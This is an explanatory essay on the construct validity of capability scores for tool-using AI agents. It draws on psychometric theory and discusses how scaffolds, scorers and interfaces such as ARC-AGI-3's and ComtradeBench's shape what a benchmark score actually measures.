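# Construct validity of capability evaluations for tool-using AI systems

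## What a capability score claims, and how the claim can fail

A capability evaluation scores an AI system on a set of tasks as evidence of an ability, such as software engineering, web research or customer service. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and companies use them to choose products. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as indicators for sorting AI models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

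Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a particular ability. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of people, and researchers now apply it to machines. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by running commands, searching the web or calling other programs. Its score is harder to interpret than a language model's score on a written quiz, because the agent depends on a good deal of software written by others and the score reflects that software too.

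### One agent, one score

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the pairing of SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as an example of what a benchmark for agents tests. SWE-agent is a program that lets a language model work inside a code repository, and Claude Sonnet 4 is a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. One such benchmark is SWE-bench, whose software-repair tasks come from real bug reports in open-source projects. Its "Verified" version has 500 tasks. If the pair solved 300 of them, a leaderboard would show 60 percent.

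A single attempt runs roughly as follows. The task set supplies the bug report and a copy of the project as it stood before the repair. SWE-agent gives the model a prompt containing the text of the report, instructions on how to work, and a list of the commands it may use. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as a search for a function name. SWE-agent runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and prompts the model for its next step. This repeats until the model submits a change to the code or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Then a separate program applies the change and runs the project's tests. If they pass, the attempt counts as a success.

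The scaffold, which many sources call a "harness", is the software around the model, here SWE-agent. It builds the model's context, passes on its tool calls, handles errors and determines when the attempt ends. Tool access is the set of tools the system may use during the test, such as a shell, a code interpreter or web search. The scorer turns an attempt into a score. Here it is a set of software tests, but in other evaluations it may be a rule, a parser or a second language model that acts as judge. The configuration is the full set of test conditions: the model, its reasoning effort (how much reasoning it may do before acting), the scaffold, the tools, the prompt, the computing resources and the scorer.

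A model's score of 60 percent on a set of 500 bugs can change with the scaffold, the step limit, the tests or the choice of bugs. A scaffold that shortens long outputs may hide a line the model needs. If the limit is forty steps, the model fails any task that takes it fifty. Tests can be loose enough to accept a wrong repair or strict enough to reject a correct one. The choice of bugs matters as much, since a different 500 would give a different score.

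Truong and Koyejo describe every evaluation as a table with the tested systems in the rows and the tasks in the columns. In their example of a knowledge quiz, the rows are 48 language models. In their SWE-bench example, the rows are 134 combinations of a model and a scaffold, because the scaffold's way of searching, using tools and recovering from errors contributes substantially to the result. They warn that an estimate of a model's "ability" from such a table is partly an estimate of the scaffold. Yet the claim that reaches the public is usually about the model, for example that Claude Sonnet 4 is good, or middling, at software engineering. This goes well beyond the record, which shows that the model and a scaffold together passed the tests for 300 of 500 bug reports. The claim extends that result to software engineering as a whole and attributes it to the model alone.

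### What it means for a score to be valid

A construct is an ability or attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast it with a criterion, which can be measured directly. For example, the share of these 500 bugs that the agent repairs is a criterion for which the related construct might be software engineering ability. Their own example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. From its success one might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first conclusion is a small extrapolation, which a tester can check by giving the system the textbook's questions. The second needs far more evidence, because expert reasoning involves much that contest problems don't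 require.

The usual definition of validity comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The chapter *Validity* in the 2014 edition applies the term to interpretations of scores for particular uses, and calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. For example, a mathematics test may work well for placing pupils in their next course but poorly for judging their teachers.

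Reliability is a separate matter. It is the extent to which a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement, or, as *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) puts it, the consistency of scores over replications of a procedure. What counts as a replication is up to the tester. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) treats differences between versions of a test as error when the tasks are a sample from a wider domain, and it treats differences between qualified raters the same way. For the repair agent, one could run the same 500 tasks twice, which shows how much the model's own randomness matters, or draw 500 new ones. If the tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error of a 60 percent score is

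$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. A rival at 61 percent on a different sample has therefore shown very little.

A score can be highly reliable and still invalid. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a preprint that examined ten agent benchmarks and found that agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a set of airline booking tasks. If the scorer applies a fixed rule to the final booking records, such an agent will pass the same tasks and score 38 percent every time the test is run. The score is worthless as a measure of skill in handling bookings, since the agent has no such skill.

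### Where the idea came from

Before the 1950s, people who built tests mostly checked them by correlating scores with an outcome of interest or by showing that the questions were a fair sample of a defined body of material. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle needs only the first check, because he only cares whether the score predicts good work. But a psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has no outcome that is itself anxiety, and no complete list of anxious acts to sample from. An APA committee drawing up recommendations for test publishers encountered this problem and coined the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

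Cronbach and Meehl's main example starts with a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an examination. If the test's only purpose is to predict sweating, that correlation is all there is to report. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation matters, because X might equally measure academic ambition. So they add results from further imagined studies. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though it should if it measured ambition. Later writers would call the first two results convergent evidence, because measures of the same construct agree, and the near-zero correlations discriminant evidence, because measures of different constructs should agree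 less.

Cronbach and Meehl base their reasoning on what they call a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. A construct without such connections cannot be tested, because no observation could count against it. Even a good record of successful predictions leaves the construct "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". They also caution against offering consistency among a test's items as proof of validity, a habit that survives in benchmark reports. High internal consistency may even lower validity when the attribute is varied.

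The same reasoning applies to the repair agent. Its 60 percent score may be a fair forecast of its success on the next batch of similar bugs, and a user who wants only that forecast can check it directly. Anyone who claims that the score shows software engineering ability must also address other explanations: the model may have seen the published repairs during training, the scaffold may have done the difficult searching, or the tests may have accepted bad repairs. These explanations imply different results for bugs reported after training ended, or for the same model in a simpler scaffold, so testers can tell them apart.

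Samuel Messick unified the separate kinds of validity in a 1989 handbook chapter and restated his view in 1995. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the 1995 paper, defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Predictive success and content coverage are evidence used in that judgment. Cronbach and Meehl had defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, but Messick also allowed scores to describe groups, environments, institutions and objects, which leaves room for software.

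The *Standards* of 2014 keep the unified view and sort the evidence by source. *Validity* names five:

- **Test content.** Experts compare the tasks with a description of the domain. For an agent they might ask how much of a software engineer's work consists of repairing bugs that someone has already described.
- **Response processes.** A test of mathematical reasoning loses its meaning if pupils follow a routine that happens to fit only those items. Pupils can explain their steps afterwards; an agent leaves a log of every command it ran.
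- **Internal structure.** The relations among the items should match the theory of the construct. If the theory holds that there is one ability, the items should behave as though there were one.
- **Relations to other variables.** Convergent and discriminant evidence belongs here, and so does success in predicting an outcome outside the test.
- **Consequences of testing.** Bad effects of using a test count against validity only when an investigator can trace them to a fault in what the scores mean.

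The evidence needed depends on the propositions behind the interpretation of a score, so not every evaluation needs all five kinds. Strong support for one proposition does not make up for weak support for another. For example, a high correlation between two coding benchmarks does not rule out that both contain tasks the models have seen before.

### Measuring too little, and measuring something else

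Messick names two main threats to construct validity, and he holds that both are at work in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation is the failure of a test to cover important parts of the construct. Suppose a school tests writing with forty questions about grammar. A pupil who knows the rules of punctuation but cannot put an argument in order scores 38, while another who writes clear and lively essays with erratic punctuation scores 25. These may be sound grammar scores, but when used as writing scores they rank the pupils only by the part of writing that was easiest to mark. Adding more grammar questions would not fix this, and nobody can tell from the scores how large the error is, because the test doesn't measure the other parts of writing.

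Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. The standard school example is a mathematics test written in difficult prose. Suppose two pupils can each solve sixteen of its twenty problems when a teacher reads the problems aloud and explains the words. On the written test, the first pupil scores sixteen. The second, who is still learning English, misreads seven problems she could have solved and scores nine. The seven-point gap will probably recur if the class takes a similar test next week, but it reflects a difference in reading. Cronbach and Meehl use a similar example to show why testers should watch people work. An observer who sees that wrong answers often come from misreading the question will interpret a low score differently.

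Messick divides irrelevant variance into two kinds: construct-irrelevant difficulty, which makes a score too low, as with the second pupil, and construct-irrelevant easiness, which makes it too high. His examples of easiness are a reading passage that some pupils already know well and a music sight-reading exercise that happens to use a piece the performer has practised. The airline benchmark is an extreme case of easiness because something in the tasks or the scorer makes it possible to get passes that require no skill in booking.

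A little algebra shows why repetition does not help. Write the score of a system as

$$X = C + I + E,$$

where $C$ is the part due to the construct, $I$ a steady part due to something else and $E$ chance. If the parts vary independently across the systems on a leaderboard, their variances add up to the variance of $X$. Reliability is the steady share of the total, while the share that matters for validity is smaller:

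$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(I)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \text{construct share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Suppose the construct contributes 50 units of variance, the irrelevant part 40 and chance 10. Reliability is then 0.90, which most testers would consider good, but the construct accounts for only half of the variance in scores between systems. Averaging over infinitely many runs would remove the chance part, $E$, and raise reliability to 1, but the construct's share would rise only to 50 out of 90, or 56 percent.

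In practice nobody observes $C$ and $I$ separately, so Cronbach and Meehl suggest looking for bounds. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variance they share, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then about 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. The relevant part therefore seems to be between 36 and 84 percent, which is a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid".

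Evaluations of agents face both threats. A benchmark labeled "tool use" that counts successful calls to other programs is the counterpart of the grammar test, and Caban gives it as an example of measuring only what a machine can easily score. A call succeeds when its form is right and the other program answers. The count does not measure whether the agent chose a sensible tool, noticed that the answer was absurd or knew when not to use tools, so an agent could do very well on the benchmark and still cause serious problems in an office.

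The best example of irrelevant variance comes from benchmarks in which the agent deals with a customer. Real customers are slow and expensive, so testers usually have a second language model play the part. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, on the retail tasks of a benchmark called τ-Bench. The agent's success rate differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers asked more questions than real ones and were more polite. They made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately hard ones, so the same test contained both irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. The 9-point gap is the largest found, on one kind of task, and other benchmarks may be less affected. Handling different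 kinds of customers is part of customer service, but the tester chooses the simulator, so differences in score caused by that choice don't reflect the agent's ability.

Most cases are less clear, and Messick himself calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He observes that skill in explaining mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. The purpose of the test matters too. If a school only wants to predict who will pass a course that involves a lot of reading, the reading in the mathematics test helps the prediction, and the school doesn't need to remove it. School examiners face the same problem when they decide who may use a calculator or have extra time.

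### How the idea reached machine learning

For most of its history, machine learning did not need this vocabulary. Researchers trained a system on one part of a dataset, tested it on another, and seldom claimed more than accuracy on similar data. Salaudeen and colleagues trace how the claims broadened once a single model could attempt almost any task, and developers began to present narrow tests as evidence of general reasoning.

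Most accounts of how measurement theory entered the field begin with two 2021 publications. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to fairness research and, in Caban's summary, showed that fairness measures routinely capture something other than what they are meant to capture. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues examined benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote their definition of a benchmark as a combination of one or more datasets and a metric that the research community conceives of as representing a task or a set of abilities. The difficulty lies in the last part of this definition, because the datasets and metric produce only a number, which represents an ability only because people interpret it that way.

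Later work has mostly tried to specify how to get from a concept to a measurement. Branford and Kraft describe a scheme by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that separates the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it for a given purpose, the instrument and the resulting measurements. "Mathematical ability" may mean accuracy in a particular application to a software engineer and resemblance to human thought to a cognitive scientist. A benchmark can't be validated until someone settles which of these it is meant to measure. Benchmark builders often skip that step. In one review of 445 language-model benchmarks, about half used a contested definition of their concept or none at all.

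The theory borrowed from human testing does not fit agents perfectly. When pupils take the same exam under the same conditions, it is obvious whose ability each score describes, even when it is unclear which ability. With an agent, evaluators have to decide what is part of the test-taker and what is part of the test conditions, and the scaffold could count as either.

### Four views of what the score should describe

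Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this kind of dispute. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Collecting more data may never resolve their disagreement. Much of the argument over agent scores is similar, because people looking at the same result disagree about what the score was meant to measure.

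Suppose a tester replaces SWE-agent with another scaffold, changes nothing else, and sees Claude Sonnet 4's score rise from 60 to 66 percent. If the score should describe the model, the six points are construct-irrelevant variance, which the tester should hold constant or average away. If the score should describe the system as people use it, the two scaffolds make two different systems, both scores are correct, and the only mistake would be to report a scaffold that no customer runs. If the score should describe the most the model can do, often because the question is whether the model is dangerous, then 60 percent was too low, 66 may be too low as well, and the tester should put more work into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. A fourth view holds that nobody can interpret the six points until someone states the claim the score has to support. This view draws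 on Michael Kane, who treats validation as a check on each inference between a score and a decision.

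## The view that a score should describe the model alone

Most people who read agent scores want to compare models. A company that has already written its own scaffold wants to know which model to put in it, and someone who follows the field wants to know whether this year's models are better than last year's. For these readers, the six points that Claude Sonnet 4 gained from a change of scaffold are construct-irrelevant variance. If a rival model scores 63 percent in a third scaffold, between Sonnet's 60 and 66, the scores don't show which model is better. Evaluators should therefore vary only the model and give every model the same interface.

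That interface should also do as little as possible. A scaffold that located the faulty file, drafted a repair and reran the tests would treat two models equally, but it would hide the difference between them, because its programmer would have done the hard part for both.

### ARC Prize's minimal interface

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, designed one on the principle that a score should describe the model alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click, but is not told the rules or what counts as winning. To score a level, the benchmark divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took and squares the result, so a system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent.

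Under the paper's rules, ARC Prize gives every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. It uses the prompt to tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, ask for the next action, and explain that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

ARC Prize's reasons start from its definition of general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for. It sees two ways a scaffold can make a system appear to have this ability. In the cruder case, the builder already knows the games. To show the extreme, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying recordings of human players. In the subtler case, the builder has not seen the particular games but knows what ARC games are like, and writes suitable strategies into the scaffold or merely picks suitable tools. The score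 then includes some of the builder's intelligence. ARC Prize had earlier made the same complaint about older game-playing systems, writing that they "encoded developer intelligence".

Another reason to score the model alone is to make its result comparable with people's. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested at a centre in San Francisco. They met each game for the first time, with no briefing on strategy and no external tools. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. If the model's score is to show how it compares with these people, the model should play under the same conditions. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give all test-takers, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none has extra information, context, strategy or answers. Code execution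 and web search stay off unless they are declared in the test's published settings.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed ARC-AGI-3, argues that if ordinary people can solve the benchmark's games without instructions or tools, a truly general AI should not need special help either. His argument appears in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

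The minimal interface is more than an experimental control, because ARC Prize counts coping without task-specific help as part of the ability being tested. A score earned with such help would measure something else. Other benchmarks need to check whether this argument applies to the abilities they test, since using an editor, for example, does not make someone a less capable software engineer.

### Does a scaffold's advantage carry over?

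ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The model stayed the same throughout. In a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a scaffold and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent either way.

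*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first, which follows from the results, is that the model can read the grids and work the controls, because it did very well once somebody supplied a good strategy. The second is that specially engineered scaffolds are not a measure of progress, because their gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. The pair of results is weaker evidence for this second conclusion than it looks. The Decoder calls the 97.1 percent game a "known environment", but according to the paper, neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked on. The Duke scaffold apparently carried over to one game its builders had not targeted and was useless in another.

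The pair does show how uneven a scaffold's contribution can be. For the same model, it added 97 points in one game and nothing in the other. The average over the two is about 49 percent, but it depends mostly on which games happen to suit the scaffold, so a reader who took it for a property of Opus 4.6 would be badly misled.

Later evidence on transfer is mixed. In the first milestone round of the foundation's 2026 competition, ARC Prize (2026) found that one prize-winning entry had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off. But NVIDIA reports that a general-purpose agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent, and Strands Agents reports 99.95 percent for the same model in its own open-source scaffold. Both companies are describing their own products, so these figures need independent confirmation. If they are confirmed, a general scaffold can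 still help enormously, which would weaken the charge of overfitting. The argument about irrelevant variance would still apply, because the extra 70 points would not show how Opus 5 compares with another model.

### A rule for what to leave to the model

"As little as possible" is a vague instruction. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, offer a more exact one. They write a score as

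$$S(m, c, j),$$

the reward that model $m$ receives when it runs in scaffold $c$ and scorer $j$ grades the result. A leaderboard fixes one scaffold $c_0$ and one scorer $j_0$, changes only the model, and invites readers to treat the differences as properties of the models. Two propositions state when that reading fails and when it holds.

The first concerns failure. Suppose the scaffold makes every decision on which success depends, while the model only fills in blanks in a template. Suppose too that the scorer checks only the form of the submission and what the submission reports about itself. Then any two models that fill in the template equally well get the same score:

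$$S(m_1, c_0, j_0) = S(m_2, c_0, j_0).$$

Analyzing the leaderboard cannot reveal a difference between them, even with more tasks of the same kind, because the difference never affected the data.

The second proposition reverses both assumptions, so the model makes all the decisions that matter and the score rises strictly with the true quality of the work. The tester also gives each model the same seeds, numbers that fix the random events in the test, such as when a server fails. The score then depends only on the model's decisions, so a difference between two models' scores reflects a difference in their behaviour.

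Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition that an auditor can check. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the scaffold actually leaves to the model. A claim about the model's capability makes sense only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}.$$

A benchmark might claim to test recovery from errors but run models in a scaffold that automatically retries every failed request. This fails the condition because retrying is part of the ability the benchmark claims to test, but the scaffold does it instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues see only two fixes. The tester can let the model decide whether to retry, or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

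This rule is more permissive than ARC Prize's because it lets a scaffold do anything the test does not claim to measure. The rule is necessary but not sufficient, since the model must also actually make different choices on different occasions, and those choices must affect the result. In one of their experiments, models could either retry a failed request or skip it. They never skipped in 120 runs, so the experiment could not measure how good that decision was.

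### A benchmark that a script could pass

Zhang and colleagues arrived at the rule after a problem with their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which simulates a tedious office job. An agent must download every page of a set of trade records from a mock online service, remove duplicates, drop the rows that contain totals, and retry when the service fails. The service is designed to create these difficulties. The agent must then submit the cleaned records with a short description and a log of what it did.

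On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude, two frontier models from different companies, both had a mean score of 97.5 out of 100. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

One cause was the scaffold, which used fixed rules to retry failed requests, remove duplicates, drop the totals, fetch the remaining pages and submit the result. The model chose little more than which query to run and when to stop. On one task, two unrelated open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, received exactly the same score on every seed.

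The scorer was the other cause. It awarded points under six headings, including correctness, but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. For correctness, it checked only whether the number of submitted rows matched the number the agent had declared. For robustness, it gave credit for writing a retry in the log. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three prepared submissions with equally tidy documentation. The correct records and a set of 2,345 invented records both scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648. Correct records lost about 0.4 when their description contradicted them.

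The repair changed both parts. A slim scaffold left every step to the model, including writing out the final records. The new scorer compared those records with the true set, which the testers could regenerate exactly from the seed. It used $F_1$, a standard measure that combines precision $P$, the share of submitted records that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true records that the agent submitted:

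$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that submits only correct records but misses a third of them has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.67$, which gives 0.80.

To find out which change mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the duplicate-removal task in both scaffolds, five seeds each, and graded every run with both scorers. In the original scaffold all seven models had the same mean scores, 0.987 from the original scorer and a perfect 1.000 on $F_1$. In the slim scaffold the means differed:

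| Model | $F_1$, slim scaffold | Original scorer, slim scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Correcting the scorer alone left all seven models tied, because the scaffold had produced identical submissions for every model. The scores spread out when only the scaffold was corrected, but much of that spread came from scoring errors. Four models submitted perfect records, yet the original scorer gave them scores from 0.768 to 0.948. It also gave Llama more than half marks for records that were all wrong. The scores separated the models by the quality of their work only when both were corrected, and even then the four best tied because the task was too easy for them.

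In a longer run with eight models and five tasks, mean $F_1$ ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar means, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5 scored zero in its worst run and Haiku never scored below 0.787. The original leaderboard could not have shown that difference, because the scaffold did the same work for every model.

ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and the experiment covered only a handful of tasks from one kind of clerical work, on a benchmark that the same researchers had built. They had finalized its scaffold, scorer and leaderboard before they suspected the problem, so they did not design it to fail. The high original scores were also accurate for the complete system, which returned perfect records with the original scaffold in the two-by-two experiment. It would have served someone who wanted only the records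 well.

### The same audit on other benchmarks

The faults of ComtradeBench do not always occur together. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the previous section, has a sound scorer by this test. The scorer passed a successful attempt that Zhang and colleagues replayed, and failed it when they corrupted one database change or one required answer.

τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, which differ in ways that a reader of the scores would not notice. One ends the attempt when a model writes a badly formed tool call, while another lets the attempt continue. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in all four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in the stricter of these two scaffolds and 0.400 in the more lenient one, a difference of four tasks. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. Across all the runs, the scaffold accounted for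 2.9 percent of the variance in scores and the model for 0.8 percent, with most of the rest due to differences between tasks.

These numbers are rough. The researchers ran each combination once, and when they repeated one with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant. The results are a reason to doubt a ranking based on a single scaffold, but they don't establish a different ranking.

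The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can write a correct call to another program. One of its scorers compares the structure of the call with a specification. Zhang and colleagues gave this scorer five prepared answers for each of 400 tasks, and it accepted every correct call and rejected every call with wrong values, wrong names or missing arguments. The scorer never runs the call, so a pass does not show that the call would have worked. Zhang and colleagues did not examine BFCL's scaffold.

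The audit then matches each benchmark to the strongest claim its scores can support. The original ComtradeBench measures only whether an agent's report about itself has the right form. BFCL measures whether calls meet a specification, and τ-bench measures a model and scaffold together. A claim about the model alone requires a scorer that tracks correct work, a scaffold that lets the model make the decisions credited to it, and runs that others can reproduce. A wider survey of nine benchmarks, based partly on their scorers' code, found that only ComtradeBench graded form alone, so scorers that ignore the truth this completely seem rare. Uncontrolled scaffolds are probably the more common problem, though the audit measured their effect on only two benchmarks.

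### A minimal scaffold is still a scaffold

The main objection to this view is that no model can take an agent test without some software around it. Someone has to decide what the model sees, how it replies, what happens after a mistake and how much it may write. In the notation above, $S(m, j)$ is undefined because it leaves out the scaffold. Even a minimal scaffold requires these choices, and they may suit one model's training better than another's.

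For example, ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* specifies which reply formats its testing program accepts, and the program prompts the model again when a structured reply is invalid. A stricter program would count the invalid reply as a failure, which would lower the score of a model that makes formatting errors.

The interface's handling of memory matters more. Between turns, the interface kept a model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning, and it dropped the oldest part of the history when the history grew long. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning still in view. A model trained to write its plans into its replies would lose less. The interface can also mislead people who study why models fail. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with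 ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the two models had played. OpenAI later saw confusion like theirs in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of it to the interface.

Comparing a model with a person who has no tools does not settle whether a score should describe the model alone. As ARC Prize points out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But they remembered why they had made their last move. A model tested under the same external conditions may therefore not have the same chance to use what it has worked out.

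ComtradeBench has the same difficulty after its repair. The slim scaffold required models to write out every record, which took about 40,000 tokens (the units of text in which models read and write) on one task with 750 records. The limit was 6,000 for some models and 12,000 for others, so none could have finished. Zhang and colleagues left that task out of their results. They also investigated GPT-4o's poor score for removing duplicates with thirty further runs. In every run, the model began by asking for page 0 of a service whose pages start at 1. The service returned an error marked as worth retrying, although repeating the request could never work. In 14 runs the model eventually asked for page 1 and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16 it repeated the request until it gave up. A clearer error message might have changed the score considerably without any change to the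 model.

It is also not always clear what "the model" includes. ARC Prize gives models no tools, but its paper acknowledges that a company's service may use hidden tools. ARC Prize expects the best scaffolding ideas to end up in such services. Asking models to reason step by step began as a technique applied from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A scaffold's contribution can thus become part of the model when the developer moves it behind the interface.

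The second proposition does not remove the objection, because it guarantees only that a difference in scores reflects a difference in behaviour under the scaffold the tester chose. Two scaffolds could both leave every claimed decision to the model but differ in whether they keep its past reasoning. The proposition does not imply that they would rank the models in the same order.

Defenders of the view can accept all this and still prefer a shared interface. If each developer chose its own scaffold, a gap between two scores would reflect both the quality of the models and each company's engineering effort, and outsiders could not separate the two. A comparison under a shared interface may be imperfect, but everyone can see what the models had in common. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so a critic can identify a setting it objects to, change it and report the result, as OpenAI did.

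ARC Prize has moved in this direction. In its paper, it promised an official leaderboard with no scaffold. It now allows two sets of results under separate labels: a "Standard harness" with the same plain interface for every company's models, and a "Provider Adapter harness" with the memory features that each company designed for its own models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. ARC Prize uses the standard harness for comparisons between companies.

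The foundation defends the standard version on the grounds that it leaves the model to decide what to preserve in its notes. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the dispute is whether that decision belongs in $D_{\text{claimed}}$. If managing notes is part of learning an unfamiliar game, a company's memory feature does some of the work that the test is meant to measure. If it is only bookkeeping, the plain interface adds construct-irrelevant difficulty, and more for some models than for others. A shared interface doesn't settle this question, but a tester who uses one must take a public position on it.

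## The view that a score should describe the system as it is used

People use models inside larger systems. A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for example, runs a model inside a product such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, or inside a scaffold that a colleague wrote, each with its own tools, memory and stopping rules. A score should describe the performance this programmer gets, so a buyer would want to know that Claude Sonnet 4's results differ by six points between two scaffolds.

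The view also rests on how developers now train models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes developers training planning, tool use and error recovery directly into models through practice in interactive environments. It also covers "co-evolution", in which developers use records of past runs to update both the model and the scaffold. A model trained this way comes to depend on certain ways of keeping context and calling tools. If a tester removes them, the model faces conditions that were not in its training, and any points it loses reflect construct-irrelevant difficulty, like that of hard prose in a mathematics test.

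### What a model loses between turns

OpenAI made this argument in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. During training and in ChatGPT and Codex, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older part, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's interface at the time had neither feature.

Suppose a model playing a game presses a key and a blue block moves left. The model reasons that the key may move every blue object, and plans to test the idea by pressing the key again next to a wall. Its visible reply contains the move and perhaps a short note. The interface saves the reply and the new grid but discards the reasoning. On the next turn, the model has a record of which key it pressed but not why, unless the note explains it. It has to work out the game again from that record and may arrive at a different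 guess, which makes it hard to finish an experiment that takes several turns.

The interface also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a grid of 64 by 64 cells takes 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 grids. The first grids dropped were from the opening moves, when the model was finding out what the keys do, and its notes from those turns were dropped too. The model also played much of a long game with a nearly full context, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

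OpenAI reports that with both features on, Sol spent less time reasoning before each move and followed more coherent strategies. It roughly tripled its score on the public games while generating about a sixth as many tokens. The reduction in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that doesn't have to rebuild its understanding every turn needs to write less.

OpenAI ran this test and stood to gain from the result, because it sells both the model and the Responses API, the programming interface that provides the two features. It also advises people who compare models to rely on evaluations that use these settings. But the effect is not just marketing, since ARC Prize's own later runs of GPT-6 Astra also improved greatly with such features.

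Developers also use the same system in different ways, so "as it is used" may not describe a single setup. OpenAI advises developers to choose the Responses API over its older Chat Completions API, which suggests that some still build on the older one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an interface of the older type, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. The low score may have been the more accurate one for a customer whose software still discards the model's reasoning.

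### An agent as a pair

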